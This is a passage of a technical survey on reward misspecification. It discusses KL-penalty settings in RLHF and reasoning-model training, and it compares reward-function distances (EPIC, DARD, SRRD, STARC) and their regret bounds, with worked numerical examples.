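The bounds depend only on the ratio of ε to β, so a value of β means little unless you know the scale of the reward. Keeping total variation below 0.1 requires a reward error of at most about a fifth of β, which is 0.02 when β is 0.1 and 0.0002 when β is 0.001.

The larger published values of β are around 0.1. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses 0.1. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares three values and gets the best results with 0.03, while smaller values make the gains less stable. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests values from 0.002 to 0.1 in a method that trains on comparisons between responses, and the smallest does best. A separate judge, standing in for the true reward, gave the model a peak rating of 357 with β at 0.1 and 1,122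 with β at 0.002, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the reward is off by even 0.01, a β of 0.002 allows a total variation of 0.99, so the setting that produced the best model in that experiment guarantees almost nothing about behavior.

Reasoning models, which learn to work through mathematics or programming problems at length, usually train with a smaller penalty or none. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a β of 0.001. Its algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The division affects the ratio of ε to β. If a reward model's small errors give 16 equally good responses slightly different scores, dividing magnifies those errors until their standard deviation is 1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the average but does not divide.

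DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in that report, trained for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Each replacement lets the policy move further from the starting model. If training converges before each replacement, the second round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) again, for a total of exp(2r/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the best policy in round i is the same as the best policy under a penalty of β/i against the original reference. With β = 0.001, the equivalent penalty after 26 rounds is about 0.00004. DeepSeek's rounds probably didn't converge, so the actual effect was probably smaller, but the penalty still held the final model to its starting point less firmly than 0.001 suggests.

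Other developers drop the penalty, for different reasons. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty is used because a learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar responses, and that a rule-based checker doesn't have this problem. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026) didn't have enough GPU memory to hold a reference model alongside the model being trained. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different subjects benefit from different penalties, and that mathematics can do better with a weak one or none. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists several projects that omit the penalty, but also two that keep it and report large gains.

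When β is zero, the objective doesn't involve the starting model at all (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The smoothness bounds no longer apply, and the best policy can jump at ties again. A β of 0.001 is hardly better. If a checker awards only 1 or 0, one wrong verdict on any response makes ε equal to 1. The bound on total variation is then tanh(500), which is indistinguishable from 1.

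Small penalties can still matter in practice. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without a penalty easily collapsed, and a β of 0.0001 prevented this. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports a collapse without the penalty in small experiments that gave a reward only at the end of a task. The smoothness bounds can't explain these results, since at β = 0.0001 they are too loose to be useful for any realistic reward error. The penalty seems to stabilize the training process itself.

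In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), developers trained a model with β at 0.001 and then continued training it, once with the same penalty and once with none. With the penalty, the policy moved back toward the reference until the KL divergence was close to zero, and its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving much. The developers released models trained without the penalty. A penalty of 0.001 should be far too weak to cause this, because a gain of 0.01 in average reward is enough to offset a KL divergence of 10. So training was probably not moving toward the policy with the highest penalized reward. One possible cause is the formula that many developers, including Skywork's, use to estimate the KL divergence from samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* found that the formula's gradient is biased and can be very large for tokens that the current policy gives much less often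 than the reference does.

Policies can also stay near their starting point without a penalty. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a small model on mathematics with GRPO, which raised its average accuracy from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. The paper takes this as a sign that the policy stays close to the base model either way. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, since two models can solve the same share of problems with very different answers. If the inference is right, two such runs on slightly different rewards would probably behave alike too, but because training changed the model little, not because of the penalty.

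## How can a distance ignore differences that do not matter?

The bounds so far apply only if the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every transition. Multiplying the proxy by 100 or adding potential shaping breaks that condition, even though neither changes which policy is best. Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids this problem by converting each reward function to a standard form before comparing them. The conversion first removes potential shaping, a step called canonicalization, and then removes differences in scale.

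### Removing the potential

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, so raising a state's potential increases the reward for every transition into it and decreases the reward for every transition out of it. Apart from a shift that all states share, the average reward for leaving a state falls by exactly as much as its potential rises, so subtracting that average removes the potential.

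To compute the averages, choose one distribution over states and one over actions, such as uniform ones. Draw S and S′ independently from the first and A from the second. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over the random draws. Now shape R with a potential Φ, and write Φ̄ for the average potential. The four terms change by the following amounts:

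- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping itself
- γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′)
- Φ(s) − γΦ̄, which cancels the −Φ(s)
- γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄, which cancels what the previous two terms left over

The changes add up to zero, so R and its shaped version have the same canonical reward. The last cancellation works because S and S′ have the same distribution and therefore the same average potential.

Suppose there are two states, x and y, with γ = 0.5, and the reward doesn't depend on the action. R gives 1 for moving from x to y and 0 for everything else. The shaped version uses Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4.

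| Transition | R | Shaped R | Canonical reward of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| x to y | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| y to x | 0 | −4 | 0.125 |
| y to y | 0 | −2 | −0.125 |

Under R, the average reward is 0 for leaving y, 0.5 for leaving x and 0.25 overall, so the canonical reward for moving from x to y is 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Under the shaped reward, these averages are −3, 1.5 and −0.75, and the canonical reward is again 3 + 0.5 × (−3) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.75) = 0.375.

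Canonicalization is itself a potential shaping, with a potential equal to the average reward for leaving each state plus a constant. The canonical reward therefore orders policies exactly as R does. It is the only shaped version of R in which the average reward for leaving each state is zero. In the table, the two canonical rewards for leaving x add up to zero, and so do the two for leaving y.

A language model that receives one score per response has no later rewards, so γ is 0 and the canonical reward is the score minus the average score for that prompt. Two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt therefore have the same canonical reward.

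### Removing the scale

The second step compares the two canonical rewards on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution. Let ρ be their correlation. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between them:

√((1 − ρ)/2)

Computing a correlation involves subtracting each quantity's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Multiplying R by 100 multiplies both its canonical reward and the standard deviation by 100, so ρ stays the same. The distance between R and 100R is therefore 0. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R have a correlation of −1, so they are at the maximum distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

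The square root makes EPIC a pseudometric. If we standardize both canonical rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average squared difference between them is 2 − 2ρ, so the EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square difference. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality. For example, if a stand-in reward is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, then the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward.

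Ignoring scale is a drawback when training includes a KL penalty, because R and 100R then lead to different policies.

### Four rewards on a small grid

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the distance with four reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid. Two of them, Sparse and Dense, look different when plotted, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the distance between them is 0.

The other two, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy as long as every move goes in the intended direction. Their distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The difference matters if the grid is slippery and moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Under the best policy for Cliff, the agent then walks along the top row, where it incurs a penalty of 1, to avoid slipping from the middle row into a cliff with a penalty of 4. Someone who trained a policy on each reward in the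 grid without slipping would see the same behavior from both and could wrongly conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

Gleave and colleagues tried two more obvious ways to ignore shaping. The first is to correlate the returns of whole runs. Shaping changes the return of a run by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all runs that begin in the same state, so the correlation is unaffected. But if runs begin in different states, the change varies between runs, and a suitable potential can push the distance close to 0 or 1. The second is to search all rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version nearest to the other reward. This works in principle, but in large environments the search relies on gradient descent, which may not find the nearest version.

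*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* tested all three methods on a simple task in which a program pushes a point along a line toward a target. For one pair of equivalent rewards, correlating returns gave a distance of 0.56 and searching gave 0.58, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. A low-precision version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the rewards took over four hours.

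### The regret theorem

Let π* be the best policy for the true reward R, let π̂ be the best policy for the proxy R̂, and let d be the EPIC distance between the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues prove that for finite sets of states and actions,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · d / (1−γ)

‖R‖ is the root-mean-square true reward over the coverage distribution, and it restores the scale that the distance removed. K is the largest density ratio, meaning that at every time step, each transition is at most K times as likely under either of the two optimal policies as under the coverage distribution. If either policy ever makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, K is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

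The proof adapts the three-step argument for rewards that never differ by more than ε.

1. Divide each canonical reward by its root-mean-square size. The root-mean-square difference between the results is 2d, and an average absolute difference is never larger than a root-mean-square one, so the two standardized rewards differ by at most 2d on average over the coverage distribution.

2. Take either of the two policies. At any step it makes each transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution does, so the rewards differ by at most 2Kd on average over the transitions it makes. Its returns under the two rewards therefore differ by at most 2Kd/(1−γ). As before, the regret is at most twice this, or 4Kd/(1−γ).

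3. This regret is in standardized units. To convert it back, multiply by the root-mean-square size of the canonical reward. That reward is a sum of four terms, each with a size of at most ‖R‖, so its size is at most 4‖R‖. Multiplying 4 by 4 gives the 16.

Steps 1 and 3 assume that the coverage distribution draws the state, the action and the next state independently, from the same distributions as canonicalization does. The theorem's statement omits this assumption. Step 1 is easy to repair for other coverage distributions, because subtracting a constant from a reward is harmless. Step 3 is harder to repair, because canonicalization averages over transitions that the coverage distribution may omit, and large rewards on those transitions can make the norm of the canonical reward much bigger than 4‖R‖.

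Like the earlier bound of 2ε/(1−γ), the theorem limits lost reward and does not limit behavioral divergence.

### Comparing rewards without knowing the environment

The EPIC formula uses only the reward function and distributions that the developer chooses, not where actions lead, so the same distance applies to every environment with the same states, actions and discount. The environment enters the theorem only through K.

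A developer who knows nothing about the environment can use a uniform coverage distribution. K is then at most the number of combinations of state, action and next state. In the 3 × 3 grid, where the five actions are moving in one of four directions or staying put, this is 9 × 5 × 9 = 405. Restricting the coverage distribution to the 45 moves that are possible without slipping lowers the limit to 45, but K is then infinite if the grid turns out to be slippery.

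Because the distance is this general, it can't give a lower bound on regret. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart, yet the regret is zero in the grid without slipping. In the earlier environment that jumps to random states, regret is zero for every pair of rewards, so any lower bound that held in all environments would have to be zero.

EPIC also counts redistribution over next states as a difference, because redistribution is harmless only for fixed transition probabilities, and EPIC does not assume any.

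### Using the dynamics

Canonicalization draws the next state S′ independently of the current state, so it often needs the reward for an impossible transition. For a home robot, this might be the reward for teleporting across the room. A reward function written as a formula can still give a value for such a transition, but a neural network has never been trained on anything similar, so its output is likely to be arbitrary.

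Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, change the averages so that they use mostly realistic transitions. Their distance, DARD, requires a model of the environment that gives the likely next states for each state and action. The canonical reward becomes

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Potentials still cancel, and the second step is the same Pearson distance as before.

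The last term can still involve an impossible transition, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′. Suppose a robot moves one step at a time along a line, and we canonicalize its move from position 0 to 1. S′ could be −1 and S″ could be 2, so the last term may include the reward for a three-step jump. EPIC may require the reward for a jump from one end of the line to the other.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, a program steers toward a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They trained neural networks to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward, either by regression on its values or from comparisons between runs. They then trained policies on these networks' rewards and measured the policies' true return. The distances below were computed with a coverage distribution of random actions.

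| Learned reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | DARD distance from the true reward | True return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Training on the true reward gave returns of 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher, so three of the four learned rewards were good enough. EPIC puts both Bouncing Balls rewards far from the true one, and in Reacher it puts the bad reward closer than the good one. DARD ranks the rewards correctly in both environments. But in Reacher its distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return falls by more than half, and four learned rewards are a small sample.

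A further test supports this explanation of why EPIC fails. Repeating the regression on transitions with randomly chosen next states, like the ones EPIC uses, reduced the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and from 0.182 to 0.027 in Reacher. The large distances therefore came mostly from unfamiliar transitions. This doesn't make EPIC wrong, since two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions can lead to different policies if those transitions later become possible. DARD is useful when the developer expects the environment to stay the same.

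DARD also depends on the quality of the environment model. Replacing the accurate model with a learned one hardly changed most distances, but in Reacher, with transitions from an expert policy, it lowered the distance of the regression reward from 0.184 to 0.143. Errors in the model made the rewards look more alike than they were. DARD also works poorly when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, because canonicalization then leaves little except the noise in the reward model. This happens, for example, when a robot moves in tiny steps and gets more reward the closer it is to a goal.

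### When the data contain few transitions

Sometimes developers have only a record of transitions and their rewards, and can't look up the reward for any other transition. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and next cells, but a program that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that missing transitions can stop EPIC from ignoring shaping. They took eight states, gave every transition a reward of 1, and added shaping with random potentials of magnitude up to 20. The canonical reward of a given transition should not depend on the potentials, and it didn't when the data included every transition. With about a third of the transitions missing, it had a standard deviation of 2.84 across 1,000 simulations, and with 77% missing, 7.36. The usual estimate of EPIC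 adds up the rewards in the data but divides by the number a complete dataset would contain, so the potentials no longer cancel when transitions are missing.

Their own distance, SRRD, takes its averages over states that follow one another in the data. For a transition from s to s′, let S₁ be the states that follow s′, and S₂ the states that follow s, leaving out those where a run ends. Let S₃ be all the states in which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ all those in which one ends. The formula begins like EPIC's:

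R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

This cancels the potentials of s and s′. But the four groups of states can have different average potentials, and these remain. To cancel them, Nyanhongo and colleagues add one reward for leaving each group:

\+ E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₅ are the states that follow S₁, and S₆ are those that follow S₂. Their potentials each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel completely.

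The last two terms still need transitions that the data may lack, because S₆ follows S₂ rather than S₃, and S₅ follows S₁ rather than S₄. But S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄, so the data probably contains some of these transitions. If every state can follow every other, the four extra terms cancel and EPIC, DARD and SRRD give the same result.

The theoretical case for SRRD is weak. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much shaping can remain after canonicalization, as a fraction of the largest possible canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the bounds are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. But the remaining potential has the same bound, 2M, for all three. The fractions differ only because the proof divides 2M by 2Z, 3Z and 6Z, according to how many reward terms remain in each formula when transitions are missing. Extra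 terms raise the largest possible canonical reward but not necessarily the actual one, and Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may not hold in practice. They also prove a regret bound for SRRD like EPIC's, with a constant of 32 instead of 16 because SRRD's formula has eight terms instead of four.

The experiments by Nyanhongo and colleagues are better evidence. They sampled transitions from a reward and from a shaped version of it on 20 × 20 grids, so the correct distance was always 0. SRRD approached 0 with the least data. When the program could move only to neighboring cells, the data always covered less than 10% of possible transitions, and EPIC did barely better than correlating the raw rewards. SRRD still did much better than EPIC and DARD, but it takes more computation. With 100 sampled transitions and 100 state-action pairs for the averages, it needs about a million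 reward values, while EPIC needs about 10,000.

They also used the distances to work out which of several agents had produced a set of recorded runs. For each set, they either inferred a reward function from the runs or specified one directly, then classified that function by its nearest neighbors. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II's own scores as the reward, for example, accuracy was 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. This experiment did not measure how well a small SRRD distance predicts a small loss of true reward.

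SRRD's advantage was generally largest for directly specified rewards, some of which Nyanhongo and colleagues had deliberately shaped with potentials. In another test, they added random noise to the shaped rewards. When the noise was up to five times as large as the largest reward, all three distances did about as badly as a plain correlation without canonicalization.

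## Is there a distance that is small exactly when the possible loss is small?

A small EPIC distance limits the loss of true reward, but a large one doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, because EPIC counts some differences that don't affect any policy's return. In *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances that are small exactly when the possible loss is small. However, each distance applies to only one environment, and the possible loss includes losses from policies that training might never produce.

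### Canonicalize, normalize, measure

For STARC, canonicalization has to remove redistribution over next states as well as potential shaping. Pick any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward R. The canonical reward is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's own transition probabilities. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. In the earlier example of a button that leads to one of two rooms, rewards of 5 and −3 become the same as rewards of 1 and 1. Shaping cancels too. A potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward but lowers V in every state by the value of Φ there, so the other two terms add Φ(s) − γΦ(S′).

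The canonical reward is the gain from taking action a once and then following π, over following π from the start. For a language model, it is a response's score minus the average score of π's responses to the same prompt. Skalse and colleagues note that π must be the same for every reward being compared. A developer can estimate the canonical reward from sampled transitions without knowing the transition probabilities.

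The next step is to divide each canonical reward by its size, and the last is to measure the distance between the results. Either step can use any norm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) takes the reward with the smallest Euclidean length among all those that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution, then divides it by that length. The distance is half the Euclidean distance between two of these rescaled rewards. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

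Suppose a program chooses once among three actions, a, b and c. The true reward is R₁ = (1, 0, 0.9) and the proxy is R₂ = (0.9, 0, 1). Canonicalization subtracts the average, 0.633, which gives (0.367, −0.633, 0.267) and (0.267, −0.633, 0.367). Both vectors have length 0.779, and their difference, (0.1, 0, −0.1), has length 0.141. The distance is 0.5 × 0.141/0.779, or about 0.09.

### Which policies should the bound cover?

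In this example, the best policy for R₁ always takes a, and the best policy for R₂ always takes c. Using the second policy instead of the first loses 0.1 of true reward, or 10% of the range between the best and worst policies.

Switching between other pairs of policies can lose more. A policy that takes c 90% of the time and b 10% of the time earns 0.9 under R₂, the same as always taking a. Under R₁ it earns 0.81, while always taking a earns 1, so switching to it loses 19%. This is the largest possible loss from switching to a policy that earns at least as much under R₂.

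Such pairs matter because training often stops before it reaches the best policy. Suppose it starts from a policy that always takes a and stops at one that takes c 91% of the time and b 9%. The proxy return has risen from 0.9 to 0.91, but the true return has fallen from 1 to 0.819. A bound that covers only the two optimal policies would allow for a loss of 10%, while the loss here is about 18%.

Skalse and colleagues therefore ask for a bound on every such pair. They call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates π₂ at least as high as π₁,

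J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Here J₁ is the expected return under R₁, and its maximum and minimum are over all policies. The same U has to work for all pairs of rewards.

They call a distance complete if it also limits the worst case from below. For some positive constant L and any two rewards, there must be policies π₁ and π₂ such that R₂ rates π₂ at least as high as π₁ and

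J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

A complete distance must also be zero between two rewards that each give all policies equal value. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete.

The proof of soundness applies the earlier three-step argument to the standardized rewards. π₂ must score at least as high as π₁ under the proxy, but it doesn't have to be the best policy. Converting back to the original units multiplies the bound by the size of the canonical version of R₁. That size is at most a constant times the range of R₁, because after STARC's canonicalization, only a reward of zero everywhere gives every policy the same value.

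### Rewards as directions

The occupancy measure of a policy is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. With one step and three actions, a, b and c, the polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always takes the same action.

A reward is an arrow in the same space. A policy's expected return is the dot product of the policy's point and this arrow, so it rises fastest in the arrow's direction and stays constant at right angles to it. Only the part of the arrow that lies in the plane of the triangle affects the ranking of policies, because the rest adds the same amount to every policy's return. Skalse and Abate's canonicalization keeps only that part, and dividing it by its length leaves only its direction.

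In the example, the two arrows are 10.4 degrees apart, and the distance of 0.09 is the sine of half that angle. Moving across the triangle along a line of constant proxy return leads to a pair of policies with a large loss. The change in true return is the product of the length of the true reward's arrow, the length of the move, and the sine of the angle between the arrows. The pair above is 1.349 apart, so the loss is 0.779 × 1.349 × 0.181 = 0.19.

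Completeness follows from the same geometry. The polytope always contains a small ball of its own dimension, and some diameter of this ball connects two policies with equal proxy returns. Their true returns differ in proportion to the sine of the angle, so for angles up to 90 degrees, a wider angle guarantees a larger possible loss. Researchers have also used this geometry to decide when to stop training on a proxy.

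### What agreement up to a constant allows

Suppose two distances, d and d′, are both sound and complete, and let w be the worst-case loss for some pair of rewards as a fraction of the true reward's range. Completeness of d gives L · d ≤ w, and soundness of d′ gives w ≤ U′ · d′. So d is at most U′/L times d′, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. All sound and complete distances therefore agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC.

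How informative this result is depends on the constants, whose values aren't given in the theorems. With three actions and one step, the bounds are fairly tight. The worst-case loss is always between 1 and 2.31 times Skalse and Abate's distance, and in the example it is 2.1 times.

With more choices, the constants can be much larger. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible responses, half good, with true reward 1, and half bad, with true reward 0. The proxy scores every response correctly except one bad response, which it scores at 1.01. The best policy for the proxy always gives that response, so it gets a true reward of 0 when it could have got 1, the largest possible loss. But the STARC distance is only about 0.01, because the Euclidean distance averages the single error over thousands of correct scores.

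We can detect the problem with a different STARC distance. If we divide each canonical reward by its range and take the largest difference on any one response, the distance between the same two rewards is about 1. Both distances are sound and complete, yet they differ by a factor of 100 for these rewards.

This example also shows why the theorems assume finitely many states and actions. With n responses, the Euclidean version of the distance is about 1/√n while the loss stays at 100%, so no single constant works for every n. Developers can still estimate STARC distances in continuous environments by sampling, but the theorems don't cover those environments.

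### The case against EPIC and DARD

Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. For example, suppose a fair coin decides the next state, heads or tails, whatever the program does. Two rewards both give 1 for heads and −1 for tails. One adds 0.01 for action a and subtracts 0.01 for action b, and the other does the reverse. No policy can influence the coin, so the rewards rank policies in opposite orders, and their STARC distance is 1. With uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is only 0.01, because EPIC mostly compares the rewards for the coin's outcome, which are identical.

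Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in every environment. They start from two opposite rewards, shrink both, and add to each a large redistribution that is nearly the same for both. In an environment without randomness, this redistribution consists of rewards for transitions that never happen.

This doesn't contradict EPIC's regret theorem, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. The theorem compares the loss with the size of the true reward, including the coin. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should instead be compared with what a policy could gain or lose, since the scale of a reward is arbitrary. That is convincing for most learned rewards. But if the rewards in the coin example are in dollars, the wrong policy loses two cents a step, and an owner who already accepts swings of a dollar on every toss may not care.

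EPIC can also give a large distance between reward functions that always rank policies the same way. Suppose there are two states, x and y. One reward function gives 1 for taking action a in x and staying there, and 0.1 for taking a in x and moving to y. The other swaps these two values, and both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the transition probabilities, both rank policies by how often they take a in x, with later times discounted. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance is 0.70, about the same as between two uncorrelated reward functions.

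DARD uses the transition probabilities, but Skalse and colleagues find several problems with it. Its canonicalization removes shaping, but the result isn't necessarily a shaped version of the original reward, because one term depends on both the current and the next state in a way that no potential function can reproduce. The canonical reward might therefore rank policies differently from the original, and canonicalizing it again can change it further. Wulfe and colleagues don't prove a regret bound for DARD either.

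Skalse and colleagues also give a counterexample in which three states follow one another in a loop, whatever action the program takes. Two reward functions are both 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, one is 1 for action a₁ and the other is 1 for action a₂. Every policy gets a total reward of 0 under both functions, but with γ = 0.9 the DARD distance between them is 0.998, almost the maximum.

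This counterexample depends on a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues let the developer choose this distribution. If it contains only possible transitions, both canonical rewards are 0 everywhere. But when a state can have several successors, DARD's last term may still use impossible transitions, as in the earlier example of the robot on a line.

### Is independence from the environment a flaw?

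Gleave and colleagues made EPIC independent of the environment so that it would still apply if the transition probabilities changed after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this advantage.

Skalse and colleagues reply that a developer can compute STARC with the transition probabilities of the environment where the policy will be used. This works if the developer knows that environment or can sample from it. If not, a STARC distance can be badly wrong. Suppose that in the coin example, heads starts to come up 60% of the time after action a, but the coin stays fair after action b. Action a is now worth 0.21 under the first reward and 0.19 under the second, while b is worth −0.01 under the first and 0.01 under the second. Action a is now better under both rewards, so the STARC distance falls from 1 to 0. The EPIC distance, which was misleading before the change, is still 0.01 and is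 now about right.

The defense of EPIC doesn't apply to the example with states x and y, because those two rewards agree in every environment. A developer who expects the environment to stay the same has good reason to prefer STARC. It also tracked regret more closely than EPIC and DARD in experiments on small random environments.

### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behavior, using a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The model might assume that they always take the best action, or that they take better actions more often. People don't fit such models exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point to evidence that people discount the future differently from the standard formula and often care about risk as well as the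 average outcome.

Skalse and Abate use STARC to work out how far the inferred reward can then be from the true one. For two common models of noisy behavior, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true reward exactly when the demonstrator acts as the model predicts for some reward that is also within ε of the true one. Misjudging how noisy the demonstrator is therefore does no harm, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward, which does not affect the STARC distance.

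Other mistakes can be serious even if they are tiny. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.002, and the odds of choosing the better one are exp(0.002) to 1, so they choose it 50.05% of the time. If we observe 49.95% instead, we infer the opposite preference, and the inferred reward is at a STARC distance of 1 from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward has this problem, and that ruling out small rewards doesn't help. A reward can be large and still leave the demonstrator nearly indifferent if most of it is shaping.

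Someone who acts almost at random reveals little about what they want, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The results on discounting are harder to dismiss. Suppose a program can reach a goal directly or through a detour, and we change its reward by adding 980 for the step from the start to the detour and subtracting 1,000 for the step from the detour to the goal. For a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.98, this changes the value of the detour by 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so their behavior stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value changes by 980 − 990 = −10, or by +10 if both signs are reversed. If the original rewards are around 1, the two altered rewards are nearly opposite at 0.99, yet the demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.98 behaves the same under both.

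A learner that sees these demonstrations can't tell which of the two rewards is the true one. The rewards are almost 1 apart, so whatever the learner infers is at least about 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any difference in discount factor, however small, as long as actions influence what happens next. A distance of 0.5 is a large error. By their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, though they describe it as nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart.

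Being wrong about the transition probabilities has the same effect. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a program that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of those three moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for trying to go right. If moves to the left have the same values with the signs reversed, the two rewards produce identical demonstrations. On a grid without slipping, the first reward is higher for going right and the second is higher for going left.

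All of these are worst cases over every possible reward function, including ones with offsetting rewards of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might avoid them by considering a narrower set of reward functions, if that set contains the true one. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the demonstrator caused large errors in the inferred reward, but even partial improvements in the models' accuracy reduced those errors.

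### A strict notion of loss

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of regret as fairly strong, and for some purposes it is too strong. The earlier true reward of (1, 0, 0.9) and a proxy of (1, 0.9, 0) have the same best action, so full training on the proxy loses nothing. But under the proxy, a policy that always takes b scores the same as one that takes a 90% of the time and c the rest, and switching from that mix to always taking b loses 99% of the range of true reward. The STARC distance between these rewards is 0.82.

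A demonstrator who always takes the best action would behave identically under both rewards. Skalse and Abate therefore find that assuming a perfectly optimal demonstrator can't guarantee a small STARC distance, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

Someone who will train the policy to the optimum and use it only in the same environment can ignore this distance of 0.82. It matters if training may stop early or if the best option may become unavailable, as in the earlier example of three places.

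## How tight are the bounds in practice?

A correct bound on regret is useless if it exceeds any regret that could occur. The distance behind it can still be worth computing if closer rewards tend to produce better policies. EPIC's bound is almost never informative, but the distance itself predicts regret fairly well on most of the rewards that researchers have tried.

### Putting numbers into EPIC's bound

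EPIC's bound on regret is 16 · K · ‖R‖ · d/(1−γ). In the earlier 3 × 3 grid, with γ = 0.99 and a uniform coverage distribution, K is at most 405. K reaches this limit if a policy goes to a goal and stays there, because the policy then makes the same transition at every step. The bound is then 16 × 405 × 100 · ‖R‖ · d = 648,000 · ‖R‖ · d.

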